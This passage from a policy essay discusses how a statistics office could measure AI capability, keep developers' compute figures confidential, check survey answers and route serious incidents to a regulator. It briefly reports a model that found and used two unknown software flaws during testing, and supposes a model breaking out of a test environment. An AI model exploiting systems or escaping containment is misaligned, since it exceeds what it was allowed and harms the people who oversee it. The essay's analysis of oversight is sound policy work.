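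An office could try the same thing by running some models on both the old test and the new one, but the ExploitBench scores show why a simple conversion fails. The previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the original version and 5.5% on the newer one, so one old point would be worth 0.07 new points. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 39%, so one old point would be worth 0.39 new points. A dollar is worth the same on both kettles' price tags, but percentage scores bunch up near 0% and 100%, so the conversion rate depends on which model the office uses.

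Ho and colleagues, whose work Google DeepMind funded, allow for this bunching with an S-shaped curve. They give each AI model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale, and predict the score as 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has one of 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 should score about 17% and GPT-5 about 93%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and the same slope, GPT-4 should score about 0.4% and GPT-5 about 20%. GPT-5's scores on both benchmarks are far enough from 0% and 100% to show how much harder the second one is.

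The researchers fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index fixes one model at 130 and another at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), much as a price index sets one year to 100. *Messier* (2026) ranked 74 models from a different collection of results and got a similar order, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

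This is probably the best method available, but an index of capability has no natural weights. Price statisticians can use household spending to weight rent against rice, but there is no comparable basis for weighting mathematics against programming. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put GPT-6 Astra first overall with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software alone, Claude led by 167 to 164. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

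The method also needs overlap, which a very hard new test may not provide. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. Statisticians can learn almost nothing from those four zeros about how the new test relates to the old one.

The research group METR measures capability in human working time. A model's time horizon is how long a professional takes to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For GPT-4 this was about 4 minutes. The unit is easy to understand but uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise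 its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

An office would do best to publish separate series for a few subjects, with a linked index as a supplement, although the public would then get several numbers instead of one. It should decide in advance what score will lead it to introduce a harder test, and run both tests on several generations of models before dropping the old one. At Adamczewski and Bloom's budget, testing one model on their 68 problems could cost up to $20,400. The office could test released models as an ordinary customer, which is the access Whittlestone and Clark had in mind, but it would need the developers' cooperation or a law to test unreleased ones.

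### When only a few companies report

Suppose four developers report using 60, 34, 4 and 2 units of compute. If the office published the total of 100, the second-largest developer could subtract its own 34 and conclude that the largest had used at most 66, which is only 10% above the true figure of 60.

Statistical agencies use the p-percent rule to decide when such a guess is too close:

1. Subtract the two largest answers from the total. Here, 100 − 60 − 34 leaves 6.
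2. Calculate p% of the largest answer. If the agency has set p at 15, the threshold is 15% of 60, or 9.
3. Withhold the total if the remainder is below the threshold. Since 6 is less than 9, the agency withholds it.

The rule depends more on the companies' relative sizes than on how many there are. If five developers reported 20 each, the remainder would be 60 and the threshold only 3, so the office could publish. Withholding one figure may not be enough. If the office published compute for the whole industry and for everyone except the frontier developers, readers could subtract the second figure from the first to get the withheld one.

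The office could publish a range instead. If it said only that the total was between 90 and 110, the second-largest company could conclude that the largest had used at most 76, which is 27% above the true figure. Readers would miss small changes but would still notice if compute doubled. The office could also publish the exact total after a two-year delay, and tell companies about the delay when it collects their answers. That would suit economists studying the industry's growth, but it would be too late for a legislator voting this year.

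Companies can also consent to publication. *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994) records that the Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service required a respondent's written permission before publishing a survey total if that respondent accounted for 60% or more of it. If the largest developer in the example agreed, the office would next have to protect the second-largest. The two smallest companies' combined 6 would exceed the new threshold of 15% of its 34, or 5.1, so the office could publish. But requiring consent would give the largest developer a veto, which it might use whenever the figures were unwelcome.

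Ranges are probably the best choice for developers' own compute, because they don't depend on any company's permission and still give current information.

Congress could avoid the problem for data centres by not promising secrecy. The EIA publishes most of the data it collects on individual power plants and names the plants. According to an August 2025 notice in the Federal Register, one form covers existing generators and those planned to open up to ten years ahead, another covers fuel use and output, and a third collects hourly figures from 63 grid operators. The EIA's ten electricity surveys receive about 101,000 responses a year, which take an average of 2.5 hours each.

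A similar register could list each large AI data centre's location, power capacity, chips and planned expansion. Outsiders could add up the planned sites to anticipate growth before the sites opened. The filings could leave out who rented the chips and what those customers trained. Competitors and foreign governments would also read the register, so companies would probably oppose it more strongly than a confidential survey.

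### False answers, scarce staff and secret work

A developer has a reason to exaggerate its number of users if it is looking for investors, and to understate its compute if it is close to a regulatory threshold. A confidentiality pledge weakens these motives, but a company may still want its survey answers to match an exaggerated public claim.

The best checks compare quantities that have to agree. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1 kilowatt, then 100,000 chips in full use need about 100 megawatts. A company that reported 100,000 chips in full use but only 30 megawatts of power would have to explain the difference. The office could also compare companies' answers with records from utilities, chip sellers and cloud companies, though more businesses would then have to fill in forms.

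Test results are harder to check, partly because developers choose which ones to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." The office could ask developers to register tests in advance and report every result. A government laboratory could repeat a sample of the tests, but it would need expensive computing time and, for the most important results, access to unreleased models.

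The office would also need skilled staff. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, for a total of more than 800 reviews covering only part of one benchmark. AI can now do some of this work. In a later audit, a process built around AI agents found 200 broken tasks, while human reviewers found 249. But an office that relied on such agents would be using one developer's model to check the tests that rank that model against its competitors.

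Hiring a group such as Epoch AI is probably the quickest way for a new office to get expertise. The office would have to manage conflicts of interest, because OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark and Google DeepMind paid for the research on linking benchmarks. It would also need a few experts of its own to notice when a contractor's work was poor.

Some results would be dangerous to publish in full. While testing GPT-6 Astra on recent software flaws, OpenAI found that the model had discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. An office could publish the score at once and hold back the details until engineers had fixed the software, but outsiders couldn't check the result before then.

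Work on classified government contracts is a harder problem. The office could leave it out of the public totals and disclose that it had done so. But if a developer moved many of its chips from commercial to classified work, the published total would fall even though every chip was still running. Staff with security clearances could warn readers that the series had become misleading, but the warning itself might reveal too much, and waiting for clearances would slow hiring.

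### Why survey answers can't trigger an investigation

Suppose a developer's answer to a quarterly survey shows that one of its models has broken out of a test environment. A CIPSEA pledge would stop the office from telling a regulator or emergency officials. Putting the statisticians and investigators in the same agency wouldn't solve this. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22* notes that confidentiality requirements can apply even between units of one agency.

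An exception for emergencies would give the companies with the most alarming news the most reason to answer vaguely. It would also give officials little warning, because quarterly forms describe events that have already happened, sometimes months earlier.

A better answer is a separate legal duty to report serious incidents to a regulator within days, with no pledge to use the reports only for statistics. The regulator could pass its reports to the statisticians, who could count them as the EIA uses other agencies' records. The statisticians couldn't give survey answers to the regulator. If an answer alarmed them, they could remind every company of its duty to report incidents, without revealing which answer had prompted the reminder.

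Companies would have to deal with two offices and might report some events twice. A more serious problem would arise if a company ignored the reminder, because a statistician would then know about a danger but could go to prison for disclosing it. If people were later hurt, Congress would want to know why a government office had kept quiet. The office could make this less likely by leaving questions whose answers might require urgent action off its survey and having the regulator ask them instead.
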